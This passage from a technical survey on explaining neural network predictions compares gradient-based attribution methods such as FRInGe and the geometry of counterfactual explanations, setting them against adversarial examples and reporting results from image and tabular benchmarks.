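where the sum runs over the classes c. Changes in small probabilities therefore count for more. With two classes, moving a probability from 1 to 2 per cent covers about four times the distance of moving it from 50 to 51 per cent. Up to scale, this is the only metric that is unchanged by transformations that preserve all the statistical information.

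Taking square roots makes the shortest paths easy to find. If s_c = √p_c, then the squares of the s_c add up to 1, so s lies on a sphere of radius 1. Since ds_c = dp_c/(2√p_c), Fisher–Rao length is twice the ordinary length on the sphere. The shortest path is an arc of a great circle, and the distance between predictions p and q is

2 arccos(Σ √(p_c q_c)).

For example, halfway from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) lies (0.724, 0.276), rather than the ordinary average (0.7, 0.3).

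To carry these distances over to images, FRInGe uses the *pullback Fisher metric*

G = JᵀSJ, with S = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

where J is the Jacobian of the class scores and diag(p) is the matrix with the probabilities on its diagonal. For a small step v, the quantity ½vᵀGv approximates the *KL divergence* between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. *Model-centric Data Manifold* (2021) gives the result that the rank of this kind of matrix is less than the number of classes. For ImageNet it is at most 999, so almost all directions still have length zero.

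FRInGe then proceeds as follows:

1. It divides the great-circle arc into equally spaced target predictions.
2. At the current image, it computes the gradient g of the mismatch between the prediction and the next target.
3. It solves (G + λI)v = g for a direction v. The term λI, called *damping*, plays the same role as εI above. For photographs, two further terms favour smooth changes and smooth images.
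4. It moves the image by −ηv. The step size η is small enough to keep both the estimated KL divergence and the Euclidean distance below fixed limits.
5. It adds up the gradients of the predicted class's score along the path, and finally reverses the signs so that the attribution runs from the endpoint to the input.

The path may stop short of the uniform prediction. Without the Euclidean limit, the average KL divergence between the final and uniform predictions was 0.15 for ResNet-18 and 2.4 for ResNet-50. A completely certain prediction would have a divergence of 6.9. The limit reduces errors in the integral but tends to leave the path farther from its target. Even with the limit, the attributions for ResNet-50 differed from their required sum by 42 per cent on average, compared with 1 per cent for ResNet-18.

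FRInGe's path depends on the model only through its probabilities, but the method integrates the gradient of one raw score along that path. Adding the same function h(x) to every class score therefore leaves the probabilities and the path unchanged but can change the attributions.

### Results on six networks

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on about 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Its best results were on *magnitude-aligned insertion*. This test restores the highest-ranked pixels of a blurred image first, and lowers the score if the network's confidence does not recover in proportion to the attribution restored. The table includes BlurIG, a version of Integrated Gradients whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image, and two separately tuned, reduced versions of FRInGe.

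| Network | Integrated Gradients | Geodesic IG | BlurIG | No Fisher metric, no smoothing | Fisher metric, no smoothing | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.443 | 0.453 | 0.577 | 0.414 | 0.399 | 0.597 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.516 | 0.523 | 0.619 | 0.491 | 0.477 | 0.648 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.577 | 0.567 | 0.662 | 0.568 | 0.554 | 0.679 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.588 | 0.588 | 0.666 | 0.591 | 0.581 | 0.691 |
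| Inception-v3 | 0.673 | 0.647 | 0.735 | 0.688 | 0.681 | 0.761 |
| VGG-19 | 0.479 | 0.487 | 0.596 | 0.427 | 0.413 | 0.588 |

FRInGe came first on five of the six networks but did less well on other measures. On every network, BlurIG had the best ordinary insertion and deletion scores, and SmoothGrad also beat FRInGe on deletion. FRInGe scored about the same as most of the other methods on infidelity. Its maps were more stable than those of Integrated Gradients on two networks and less stable on four.

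The reduced versions of FRInGe suggest that the Fisher metric is not the source of the improvement. Without smoothing, adding the metric slightly lowered the score on all six networks, leaving it below that of ordinary Integrated Gradients on five. The large gain appears only with the smoothing terms. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest that BlurIG may benefit from tests that blur the image, because its own path also blurs it. The same concern applies to FRInGe's smoothing. They also tuned FRInGe on a subset of the photographs they used for the comparison.

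Their comparison is also the larger test of Geodesic Integrated Gradients. The method beat Integrated Gradients on ordinary insertion and deletion on all six networks, which supports Salek and Enguehard's result on 100 images. But its infidelity was between 3,810 and 6,290, while every other method stayed below 3. The infidelity test adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each feature, so errors that large imply that the vector of scores has a Euclidean length of roughly 3,000 to 4,000. If the No-Cancellation axiom held, this length could not exceed the change in output, and class scores in such networks are usually in the tens at most. The version they tested must therefore have produced scores that did not add up to the change in output, or very large scores that cancelled. Ordinary insertion and deletion cannot detect a wrong overall scale because they use only the ranking of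 the pixels.

### Comparing the two designs

| | Geodesic Integrated Gradients | FRInGe |
|---|---|---|
| What determines distance | One output | All class probabilities |
| Rank of the metric | 1 | At most C − 1 |
| Starting information | A baseline image | A uniform target prediction |
| How it finds the path | Searches between two fixed images | Takes steps from the input towards the target |
| What settles ties | Closeness to the straight line | Damping and smoothing |
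| Time per image | About 840 seconds | 44 to 319 seconds, on a faster processor |

FRInGe defines its metric more completely and specifies how to handle the zero-length directions at every step. But Geodesic Integrated Gradients lets the user choose the baseline, and so decide in advance which comparison the attribution explains. With FRInGe, the comparison image depends on the classifier and the numerical settings.

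A faster variant, FRInGe-B, comes closer to the rank-one design by grouping all classes except the predicted one. If u is the gradient of the predicted class's log-odds, its metric is a multiple cuuᵀ of the rank-one matrix uuᵀ. Since

(λI + cuuᵀ)u = (λ + c‖u‖²)u,

solving for the direction returns a multiple of u. Without smoothing, the metric changes the length of each step but not its direction. Even so, FRInGe-B had better insertion and deletion scores than the full method on five of the six networks. In a separate test on 64 images it took 0.6 seconds per image instead of 6.5, but its attributions missed their required sum by 48 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the full method.

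Neither metric keeps the path near realistic images. Both depend on the model's gradients in directions normal to the data manifold, so two models that agree on all the data can have different shortest paths. In one case without smoothing or the Fisher metric, the prediction became much less certain while the image still looked like the original, similar to an adversarial example. *Prompt Geometry* (2026), which applies the pullback Fisher metric to language models, cites earlier work that used this metric to construct adversarial perturbations for image classifiers.

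Separating the effect of the Fisher metric from that of smoothing would require a version with smoothing but no Fisher metric, tuned separately and tested on the full set of photographs. Martino and Tschiatschek show a version without the Fisher metric and with only one of the two smoothing terms for a single image, and its attribution map was still speckled.

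## What separates a counterfactual explanation from an adversarial example?

Searching for a small change to an input that alters a prediction can produce either a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed therefore needs a further condition for its result to count as an explanation.

In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals With Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2024) alter a portrait that a classifier labels "not blond" in two ways. Both altered images raise the classifier's confidence in "blond" to about 99 per cent. One differs from the original by what looks like faint noise, while the other shows the person with blond hair.

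A made-up example shows how one classifier can allow both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. Suppose that in realistic inputs x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.01, so the data form a thin band along the x₁ axis. The classifier's score is f = 0.1x₁ + x₂, and the class changes at zero. The input (−1, 0) scores −0.1. The gradient (0.1, 1) points almost straight out of the band.

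| Route to the boundary | End point | Straight-line distance | Distance in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the gradient | (−0.990, 0.099) | 0.1 | 9.9 |
| Along the band | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The first route is ten times shorter, but it ends at an input that would almost never occur.

### Realism, meaning and distance along the data

Researchers distinguish counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples in three ways, which do not always agree. One is realism, which Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues (2026) use in *CounterFlow*. They require the changed input to be reasonably probable among real members of the target class, which rules out the point (−0.990, 0.099). But a realistic input can still be adversarial. Dombrowski and colleagues cite Song and colleagues, who searched a generative model's latent space for adversarial examples and checked them against human judgement.

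People should also be able to see and name what changed in a counterfactual, such as the colour of the hair. But requiring them to agree with the new label would be too strict. If a classifier relies partly on gender to detect blond hair, changing only the person's gender in a portrait may switch the prediction to "blond". People would disagree with that label, but the edited portrait is still an explanation because it shows that the classifier responds to gender.

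The geometric account measures distance along the data manifold. Dombrowski and colleagues define a counterfactual as the nearest realistic input, by this distance, that the classifier assigns to the target class with a chosen confidence. A slightly rotated digit may differ from the original in many pixels but is close to it along the manifold. In the thin band, measuring distance in standard deviations has a similar effect and makes (0, 0) the nearer of the two end points.

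This account can't replace human judgement either. If the score were 0.1x₁ + 1000x₂, raising x₂ by 0.0001 would change the class. That is a hundredth of a standard deviation, so the new input is realistic and very close to the original by any measure, but nobody would notice the difference. Only the requirement of a visible change rules it out as a counterfactual explanation.

### Gradient ascent in the latent space of a flow

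Dombrowski and colleagues search with a *normalising flow*, an invertible network g that turns random normal noise z into a realistic image x = g(z). The method has three steps:

1. Run the flow backwards to find the latent point z = g⁻¹(x) of the original image.
2. Move z in the direction that most increases the target class's score.
3. Repeat until the classifier assigns g(z) to the target class with the chosen confidence.

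To see what this does to the image, let J now stand for the Jacobian of g, and let ∇f be the gradient of the target score with respect to the image. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Jᵀ∇f, so a step of size λ changes z by λJᵀ∇f. Multiplying by J gives the change in the image to first order:

x_new ≈ x + λJJᵀ∇f.

Ordinary gradient ascent would add λ∇f. The extra factor JJᵀ is the inverse of a metric on the input space, so the step follows the steepest-direction formula G⁻¹p.

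For the thin band, g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, 0.01z₂) turns standard Gaussian noise into the data. Its Jacobian is J = diag(1, 0.01), so JJᵀ = diag(1, 0.0001). Multiplying the gradient (0.1, 1) by JJᵀ gives (0.1, 0.0001), which reduces the normal component from ten times the tangent component to a thousandth of it. The search crosses the boundary near (−0.010, 0.001), well inside the band.

The same happens with other thin datasets. A flow must squeeze noise with a spread of about 1 into a layer of width δ, so it scales the normal directions by roughly δ, and the normal entries of JJᵀ scale as roughly δ². Dombrowski and colleagues prove that these entries tend to zero as the data become thinner, if the flow closely matches the data distribution. This argument assumes a fixed classifier, and a steep enough normal slope can still offset the shrinking. For example, the score 0.1x₁ + 1000x₂ gives the step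 (0.1, 0.1).

They first tested the method on points along a helix in three dimensions, with the upper and lower halves as the two classes. Over 1,000 successful searches, the median distance from the helix was 2.34 for gradient ascent in the input space and 0.01 for gradient ascent in the latent space.

On images, the latent search produced changes that people can describe. It kept the slant and stroke width of a handwritten 4 but closed the top into the loop of a 9. On chest X-rays, it brightened the central region so the heart looked enlarged. For a network that counts pedestrians in a shopping centre, it added or removed people. The paper's preprint (Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues, 2022) gives the average distance between each original and its changed version.

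| Change | Pixel distance, adversarial | Pixel distance, counterfactual | Latent distance, adversarial | Latent distance, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 9 | 2.5 | 4.8 | 41.9 | 35.3 |
| Not blond to blond | 2.8 | 19.1 | 473.7 | 138.4 |
| Healthy to enlarged heart | 1.6 | 13.7 | 355.5 | 64.9 |
| Many pedestrians to few | 1.3 | 11.0 | 160.5 | 78.6 |
| Few pedestrians to many | 1.3 | 15.9 | 142.5 | 116.9 |

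In every row, the adversarial example is closer in pixels and the counterfactual is closer in latent space, as in the thin band. Part of this follows from the design, since each search follows the steepest direction in the space where its result is closer. The latent distances are less convincing for digits than for faces. A counterfactual 9 was on average 35.3 from its own original and 39.9 from the other images of a 4, so it was only slightly closer to the digit it was meant to explain.

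A more independent test is whether another classifier also assigns the changed images to the target class. Dombrowski and colleagues trained support vector machines, a much simpler kind of classifier, on the digits, faces and X-rays. These assigned the counterfactuals to the target class far more often than the adversarial examples. A second pedestrian-counting network also gave counts closer to the target for the counterfactuals. Adversarial examples depend more on the particular network used to find them. The real images most similar to each counterfactual also belonged to the target class more often than those most similar to each adversarial example.

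An earlier method by Joshi and colleagues also searches a latent space but adds a penalty for changing the pixels. In a comparison on faces, the penalty kept the results closer to the original images, but they transferred less well to the support vector machine. Penalizing pixel changes therefore brings back some of the original problem.

### Autoencoders and GANs

Every layer of a normalising flow has as many coordinates as the image, which takes a lot of memory at high resolution. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore also use autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Both usually have a latent space with fewer coordinates than the image, so JJᵀ removes every direction in which the generator can't move the image. A second theorem, which assumes that the generator can produce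 all the data, covers the remaining normal directions.

Real generators fall short of this. A GAN also has no built-in inverse, so finding a photograph's latent point takes a separate search, and the image generated from that point may not match the photograph. The GAN failed to reproduce an arm in an unusual position in one portrait, and it often changed backgrounds. Dombrowski and colleagues compare each counterfactual with the reconstruction instead of the original photograph, so that reconstruction errors are not mistaken for part of the explanation.

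They also used a pretrained GAN to produce portraits of 1024 × 1024 pixels. The classifier received them at 64 × 64, so each pixel in its input corresponded to 256 pixels in the portrait. The generator supplied the fine detail, most of which was missing from the classifier's input.

### Riemannian latent traversal

The factor JJᵀ also reweights the tangent directions. Suppose a decoder sends (z₁, z₂) to (3z₁, z₂, 0), so its images form a flat surface in three dimensions. For the gradient (1, 1, 5), the step is proportional to (9, 1, 0). The step stays on the surface, but it is larger in the first direction only because the decoder stretches that direction. Different latent coordinates for the same surface would give a different step.

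Pegios, Feragen and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, avoid this by measuring latent steps with the pullback metric of a variational autoencoder. If the decoder is deterministic, the metric is M = JᵀJ, and the steepest latent direction is M⁻¹Jᵀ∇f. Multiplying by J gives the direction in which the image moves:

J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀ∇f = P∇f.

The matrix P leaves every tangent vector Jv unchanged, because J(JᵀJ)⁻¹JᵀJv = Jv. It sends every normal vector n to zero, because Jᵀn = 0. The step is therefore the gradient projected onto the tangent space, as in the corrected attributions of Anders and colleagues. In the example, the step is (1, 1, 0) for any choice of latent coordinates on the surface.

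The deterministic pullback metric helps only when the latent space has fewer dimensions than the input. A normalising flow's Jacobian is square and invertible, so P is the identity and the step is the ordinary gradient. In the thin band, the step would again follow the adversarial direction (0.1, 1).

Projection also doesn't prevent a path from running along the surface into a region without data. Pegios and colleagues therefore use a decoder that produces both an average output μ(z) and an uncertainty σ(z). They design σ to be small near the latent points of the training data and to grow away from them. The expected metric is

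M = J_μᵀJ_μ + J_σᵀJ_σ,

where J_μ and J_σ are the Jacobians of μ and σ. If μ does not stretch either latent direction but σ rises at a rate of 3 along z₁, then M = diag(10, 1). The latent gradient (1, 1) becomes (0.1, 1), which turns the path so that it runs along the edge of the data. Leaving the data is still possible. Pegios and colleagues rescale every step to the same latent length, so the metric can turn a path but not slow it down. A gradient of (1, 0) would still lead straight out.

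A second version of the metric takes the classifier into account. The classifier's last hidden layer maps an input x to a vector h(x), and the decision boundary is flat in the space of these vectors. Pegios and colleagues measure a step in the input by how much it changes h(x), then pull this measure back through the decoder. Let A be the Jacobian of the map from z to h, and let w be the final layer's weights, which are perpendicular to the boundary. Ignoring the decoder's uncertainty, the step changes h in the direction A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀw, which is the projection of w onto the directions in which the decoder can change h. The path therefore heads towards the boundary as directly as the decoder allows.

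Pegios and colleagues compared their method with a normalising flow on points generated from a wavy surface with a hole in the middle. Paths from the flow and from ordinary gradient descent in the autoencoder's latent space went through the hole, while both Riemannian versions avoided it. A flow stretches and bends a cloud of noise without tearing it, so it can make the hole improbable but cannot remove it. The factor JJᵀ doesn't keep paths out of the hole either, because a step across the hole is tangent to the surface. The comparison consists of example paths on one artificial dataset, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

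They then explained predictions of income and of financial distress from two tables of personal records. The results below are for 100 steps.

| Dataset and metric | Distance to nearest training record | Distance to original | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, ordinary latent distance | 0.33 | 2.58 | 99% |
| Income, pullback with uncertainty | 0.06 | 0.79 | 96% |
| Income, classifier-aware | 0.07 | 0.73 | 95% |
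| Credit, ordinary latent distance | 0.026 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Credit, pullback with uncertainty | 0.021 | 0.55 | 92% |
| Credit, classifier-aware | 0.020 | 0.49 | 90% |

The Riemannian searches change predictions more slowly. On the income data, they had succeeded in about 70 per cent of cases after 50 steps, compared with 99 per cent for the ordinary search. Some of their advantage in distance could therefore come from stopping at less confident predictions. But when Pegios and colleagues compared results at equal confidence on the income data, the Riemannian searches still stayed closer to the training records and the originals.

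The realistic counterfactuals were still not usable as advice, because all the methods changed on average about one feature per explanation that should have stayed fixed, such as age. The latent spaces also had only five dimensions, and Pegios and colleagues note that the available methods for estimating a decoder's uncertainty work only in low-dimensional spaces.

### Flow matching and pretrained generators

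Newer methods learn how to move points from one class to another instead of following the classifier's gradient at every step. They use *flow matching*, which learns a velocity, as a Rectified Flow does, but can connect any two distributions. *Play Like Champions* (2026) uses it outside image classification to move latent points from a "losing" distribution to a "winning" one.

In *LeapFactual*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) train a flow from random noise to the latent space of an existing image generator, with the classifier's label as an input. To explain an image, they run the flow backwards under the current label, which removes information about the class but keeps features such as handwriting style. They then run it forwards under the target label. They repeat these steps, moving only part of the way each time, until the prediction changes, which keeps the result close to the original.

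LeapFactual needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works when gradients are unavailable or useless. On handwritten digits, it reached the target class in 99 per cent of cases, compared with 83 per cent for gradient search in the same autoencoder's latent space. It also changed the digits' area, slant and thickness less. Cao and colleagues say that vanishing gradients stall the gradient search before it reaches the target class. In another test, a pretrained image-and-text model took the place of a human judging whether a face was smiling. After 20 repetitions, 99.3 per cent of the images had the desired label.

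CounterFlow learns a direct route from an image of one class to an image of another, without passing through noise. Sevellec and colleagues pair each training image with a similar one from the target class and train the network to predict the velocity between them. An extra loss term favours velocities that lead the classifier to predict the target. Once trained, the network needs only the image, its current label and the target label. On CIFAR-10, all of its images reached the target class, compared with 99 per cent for an older GAN-based method and 16 per cent for FastDiME, which guides a diffusion model with the classifier's gradient.

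*SCE-LITE-HQ* (Zeid and Bender, 2026) creates counterfactual explanations with Stable Diffusion 3, a general-purpose image generator, so it doesn't need to train its own. It adds noise to a photograph's latent representation, then removes the noise step by step. At each step, it estimates the finished image and nudges the latent point towards the target class. Penalties and masks preserve the rest of the photograph. A second run can block the regions that the first one changed, to force a different explanation. The method works on portraits of 1024 × 1024 pixels.

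The nudges come from a smoothed copy of the classifier, trained to imitate the original. In a test on hair colour, Zeid and Bender measured what share of the changes that flipped the original classifier's prediction also flipped that of a smoothed classifier used as a check. The share was 44 per cent with the original classifier's gradients, 80 per cent with SmoothGrad and 87 per cent with the smoothed copy. The generator was the same in all three cases, so a realistic generator does not by itself prevent adversarial changes. However, the smoothed copy had an advantage because the classifier used as a check was trained in a similar way.

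### Changes that the classifier does not use

A strong generator creates the opposite problem. It may use what it learned about digits in training to turn a 4 into a convincing 9, including changes that had no effect on the classifier. The result would be realistic and meaningful, but only some of the changes would explain the prediction.

If the data again lie on the line x₂ = 2x₁, and the models x₁ and x₂/2 both change class at 1.5, a realistic counterfactual for the input (1, 2) might be (2, 4) under either model. This counterfactual changes both features, although the first model uses only x₁ and the second uses only x₂. Changing x₂ back to 2 shows which feature matters, because the first model keeps its new prediction and the second returns to its old one. This check requires an unrealistic input, in this case (2, 2), because the models agree on all realistic ones.

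Testing whether a counterfactual transfers to another classifier doesn't address the objection. A generator that replaced every 4 with a typical 9, without using the explained classifier, would do very well on that test, and its images would also resemble real 9s. Tests of transfer and realism detect adversarial noise, but they cannot show that the explained classifier uses the changes.

Sevellec and colleagues report that in most of CounterFlow's example paths, the prediction changes early and the rest of the path makes the new class more plausible. When they retrained the network without the classifier loss, it still changed the prediction for 68.9 per cent of CIFAR-10 images, although the classifier's only influence was sorting the training images into classes. Much of the change therefore comes from learned differences between the classes. With only the classifier loss, the images became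 unrealistic and 48.9 per cent reached the target class.

Another test is to replace the classifier, because an explanation should change when the model uses different features. Sevellec and colleagues switched off the classifier's input normalisation, which lowered its accuracy from 94.8 to 86.3 per cent. CounterFlow still reached the target every time, and a standard measure of distance from real target images rose only from 62.5 to 64.0. They take this as evidence that the method works for different classifiers, but it could also mean that the explanations reveal little about what went wrong in the damaged one. Comparing the two classifiers' counterfactuals for each image would help to decide between these interpretations, because an average over all images cannot distinguish them.

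LeapFactual keeps changing an image past the point where the prediction changes. Cao and colleagues argue that a classifier's learned boundary may differ from the true one, so an image that the classifier only just labels a 6 may lack the features of a real 6. They call counterfactuals that continue towards the true boundary "reliable". To test them, they trained a galaxy classifier on a fifth of a dataset, then added counterfactuals to the training data, labelled with their target classes. Ordinary counterfactuals lowered the classifier's accuracy from 81.1 to 79.7 per cent, while reliable ones raised it to 82.4 per cent.

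The ordinary counterfactuals probably did harm as training examples because many of them still belonged to their old class. But they show more precisely where the classifier's prediction changes. The additional changes in a reliable counterfactual show what galaxies of the target class look like, and they were not needed to change the prediction.

Zeid and Bender test counterfactuals on classifiers with a known fault. They trained one classifier on portraits in which most blond people were female and most dark-haired people were male, and another on tissue images in which all the cancer samples came from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A good counterfactual should reveal the misleading feature. They used the counterfactuals to correct each classifier and measured the share of its errors that disappeared.

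| Method | Also changes a smoothed classifier, portraits | Errors removed, portraits | Errors removed, tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 19.5% | 21.7% | −3.8% |
| FastDiME | 68.5% | 13.6% | 16.3% |
| SCE | 98.9% | 15.0% | 22.2% |
| SCE-LITE-HQ | 100% | 21.6% | 47.9% |

DiME and SCE are earlier diffusion-based methods, and the negative number means that errors increased. This test is harder to pass with an image that only looks good, because changes that the classifier ignores should do little to correct it. The portrait results also show that resistance to adversarial changes is a poor guide to usefulness, since DiME removed the most errors even though four-fifths of its successful changes did not affect the smoothed classifier.

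Even a plausible change in a counterfactual can come from the generator rather than the classifier. In one high-resolution portrait, SCE-LITE-HQ made the eyes blue as well as the hair blond, and Zeid and Bender conclude that it found a feature correlated with blond hair. But Stable Diffusion may have learned the same correlation and added the blue eyes without any influence from the classifier. Restoring the original eye colour and classifying the portrait again would distinguish the two explanations. The restored portrait could still be realistic, since blond people can have brown eyes.

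## Why do similar inputs, or equally accurate models, get different counterfactuals?

A small change to an input can move the nearest point on a decision boundary a long way, and retraining a model can move the boundary itself. Suppose a classifier assigns one class to points inside the unit circle and another to points outside it. The nearest boundary point to (0.1, 0) is (1, 0), and the nearest to (−0.1, 0) is (−1, 0). The inputs are only 0.2 apart, but their shortest paths to the other class go in opposite directions.

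Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, use this example to prove that, in general, no constant k can guarantee that the distance between two counterfactuals is at most k times the distance between their inputs. However close x and −x are to the centre, their nearest boundary points are 2 apart. A better search algorithm would not help, because both points are already the nearest.

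### How fast the nearest point moves

Away from the centre, the nearest point moves continuously, but it can move much faster than the input. Let c be the nearest boundary point, n the unit normal there that points towards the input, and d the distance between them, so the input is x = c + dn. Now move c a small distance s along the boundary in a principal direction with curvature κ, which is positive if the boundary curves round the input. The normal changes by −κs in the same direction. If d stays fixed, the input moves sideways by

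s − dκs = (1 − κd)s.

When the input takes a small sideways step, the nearest boundary point moves 1/(1 − κd) times as far. At (0.1, 0), the curvature κ is 1 and the distance d is 0.9, so the factor is 10. Raising the input's second coordinate by 0.01 moves the nearest point from (1, 0) to about (0.995, 0.0995). Leobacher and Steinicke (2018), in *Existence, Uniqueness and Regularity of the Projection onto Differentiable Manifolds*, prove the general version, which replaces κ with the Weingarten map.

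Curvature also makes gradients unstable, but its effect on counterfactuals depends on the distance to the boundary. The factor grows without limit as the input approaches the centre of the circle, where κd = 1. At a nearest point, κd cannot exceed 1. The point (−1, 0) is 1.1 away from (0.1, 0), more than the circle's radius, so κd exceeds 1 there, and it is the farthest point on the circle from that input. If the boundary bends away from the input, κ is negative and the factor is below 1, as it is for (2, 0), outside the circle, where it is 1/2.

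A jump can occur even when the boundary is flat. If one class fills the strip between x₁ = −1 and x₁ = 1, both boundaries are flat and the factor is 1, but inputs at x₁ = 0.01 and x₁ = −0.01 have their nearest boundary points on opposite sides of the strip. Jumps occur where two separate boundary points are equally near, and the factor doesn't capture them because it describes movement along one piece of the boundary.

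### Boundaries around real images

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured boundaries directly in the input space. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest change that altered the prediction, then for the shortest such change at right angles to the first, and so on until they had 50 perpendicular directions. They also sampled random directions between these. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one after changes of different lengths.

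| Length of change | Ordinary, closest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, closest direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 51% | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 10% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65% | 87% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36% | 74% |

A change of length 0.25 spread evenly over 3,072 features shifts each one by about one brightness level out of 255. These boundary points are therefore mostly adversarial examples, and realistic counterfactuals may behave differently. For the ordinary network, a search that minimizes only distance would have to choose among many very different changes of similar length. Altering the image slightly could change which one is shortest, although Paiton and colleagues did not test this.

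The boundary must curve around the image or have several pieces near it, because a single flat boundary could not be close in so many perpendicular directions. The shortest path to a flat boundary is along its normal, and any direction perpendicular to the normal runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it.

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's principal curvatures at ten points for each of 50 images. Every point had both positive and negative curvatures, so a sideways step may move the nearest point by more or less than the step's own length, depending on the direction. In the ordinary network, the average curvature tended to be negative. A boundary that surrounds the image but bulges inwards at the closest points would fit both findings. The nearest point would then move slowly along each bulge but could jump from one bulge to another.

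They also state the condition from the circle example. The boundary can have positive curvature at the point nearest the image only if the radius of curvature there exceeds the point's distance from the image, or equivalently, if κd < 1.

Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially in the directions where it was closest. But it also moved the boundary farther away, and the factor 1/(1 − κd) depends on the product of curvature and distance. If the curvature halves while the distance quadruples, κd doubles. Paiton and colleagues report curvature and distance separately, so their results do not show whether adversarial training makes the nearest point more stable. Adversarial training also made the classes across the boundary more varied for eight of the ten original classes in one architecture and six in another. If a search accepts any new class, a small change to the image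 may then also change which class the search reaches.

Their criticism of an earlier curvature formula from Poole and colleagues needs qualifying, because the formula is correct in tangent directions, where it agrees with uᵀHu/‖∇f‖. They report that it has an average error of 0.5 on a circle of radius 1. For that circle, the formula returns the correct curvature of 1 and a zero for the normal direction, in which a curve has no curvature. The average error is 0.5 because they compare both numbers with 1.

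### Equally accurate models

Two equally accurate models can have decision boundaries at different distances from the same input. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, studied this with pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image or text into a list of numbers called an embedding. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier, or head, on its embeddings. They then searched from each embedding towards the second-highest-scoring class, within a fixed radius and number of steps, and recorded how often the prediction changed.

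They related the results to two quantities. One is the first-order distance to the boundary, |g|/‖∇g‖, where g is the difference between the two highest class scores. This distance is exact for the boundary between those two classes because the head is linear. The other is the distance from the embedding to the twentieth-nearest embedding of the target class, which measures how near it is to data from that class.

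The table compares the two encoders with the most similar accuracy on each dataset and shows how much the success rate varied when Gemou and colleagues retrained only the head. The ranges in the last column cover several encoders.

| Dataset | Accuracy gap between encoders | Gap in search success | Variation in success from retraining the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.12–0.26 |
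| Simple shapes | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.11–0.13 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.06–0.36 |
| Film reviews | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.10–0.33 |
| Film posters with plots | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.12–0.59 |

The gap of 0.65 on MNIST is hard to interpret because the two encoders, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, have different embedding spaces but share one search radius. Multiplying every embedding by ten and dividing the head's weights by ten would leave every prediction unchanged, but every boundary would be ten times farther away, so the same search would fail more often. Part of the gap may therefore come from the scale of the embeddings.

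Retraining only the head avoids this problem because the embeddings stay the same. It still changed the success rate on MNIST by up to 0.26, while accuracy varied by at most 0.03. Some of this variation could come from the search, because each step in the update rule, as printed, is proportional to the target class's weights. Halving all the head's parameters would therefore halve the steps without moving the boundary. Gemou and colleagues found that the ranking of models stayed broadly the same with other optimisers and larger step budgets, so step length is unlikely to explain all the variation. Boundary distance predicted success much better than accuracy did, and adding nearness to the target class improved the prediction further.

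These results don't show that a small change to an actual image or text would change the prediction. Suppose an encoder turns a number x into (x, x²), and the class changes where the second coordinate falls below −0.1. The embedding of x = 0 is 0.1 from the boundary, but no input can cross it, because squares are never negative. Unlike a latent-space search with an image generator, the search behind these results has no decoder to turn its final point into an image. Gemou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and show the nearest training examples only as illustrations.

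Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested counterfactuals in the input space instead. They generated counterfactuals for small networks on four tabular datasets, then checked whether each one still worked on 200 altered versions of its network. Retraining from a new random starting point changed 4.57 per cent of test predictions on average, but on a breast cancer dataset, only half of the counterfactuals found with the method of Wachter and colleagues still worked after retraining. Small random changes to the weights altered only 0.95 per cent of predictions, and 96 per cent of the same counterfactuals still worked.

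APΔS, a method designed to find counterfactuals that stay valid under small weight changes, produced the closest counterfactuals in the comparison. On the breast cancer data, 94 per cent of them stayed valid after such changes, but only 11 per cent did after retraining from a new starting point. If retraining were equally likely to move the boundary either way, about half should have stayed valid. A likely reason for the shortfall is that a search for the shortest change favours places where one network's boundary happens to be unusually close, and a new network's boundary is usually farther away there.

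### Several routes to one counterfactual

A counterfactual that takes months to reach also needs a route, and there may be more than one. An applicant can raise their income first or pay off debt first and end in the same place. The data may also be sparse directly between the applicant and the counterfactual, but dense along routes on either side.

Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, choose a route by giving each path γ the length

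∫ −log p(γ(t)) ‖γ′(t)‖ dt,

where p is the density of the data. A stretch through a sparse region therefore counts as longer. To find a short path, they search a graph of nearby training points, as Salek and Enguehard do for simple data, but weight each connection by its length and the density at its midpoint. The end point must exceed chosen thresholds for density and for the classifier's confidence. Users can also delete impossible connections, such as a decrease in age. In a test on MNIST, the path led through a series of real zeros to an eight.

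FACE's trade-off between density and path length depends on the units of the features. Suppose a direct route has length 1 and density 0.05, while a detour has length 3 and density 0.5. Their weighted lengths are 3.0 and 2.1, so FACE selects the detour. If both features are measured in units ten times smaller, lengths grow tenfold and densities fall a hundredfold. The weighted lengths become 76 and 159, so FACE selects the direct route. A dense path also consists of different people's records, so it does not show that any one person could move along it.

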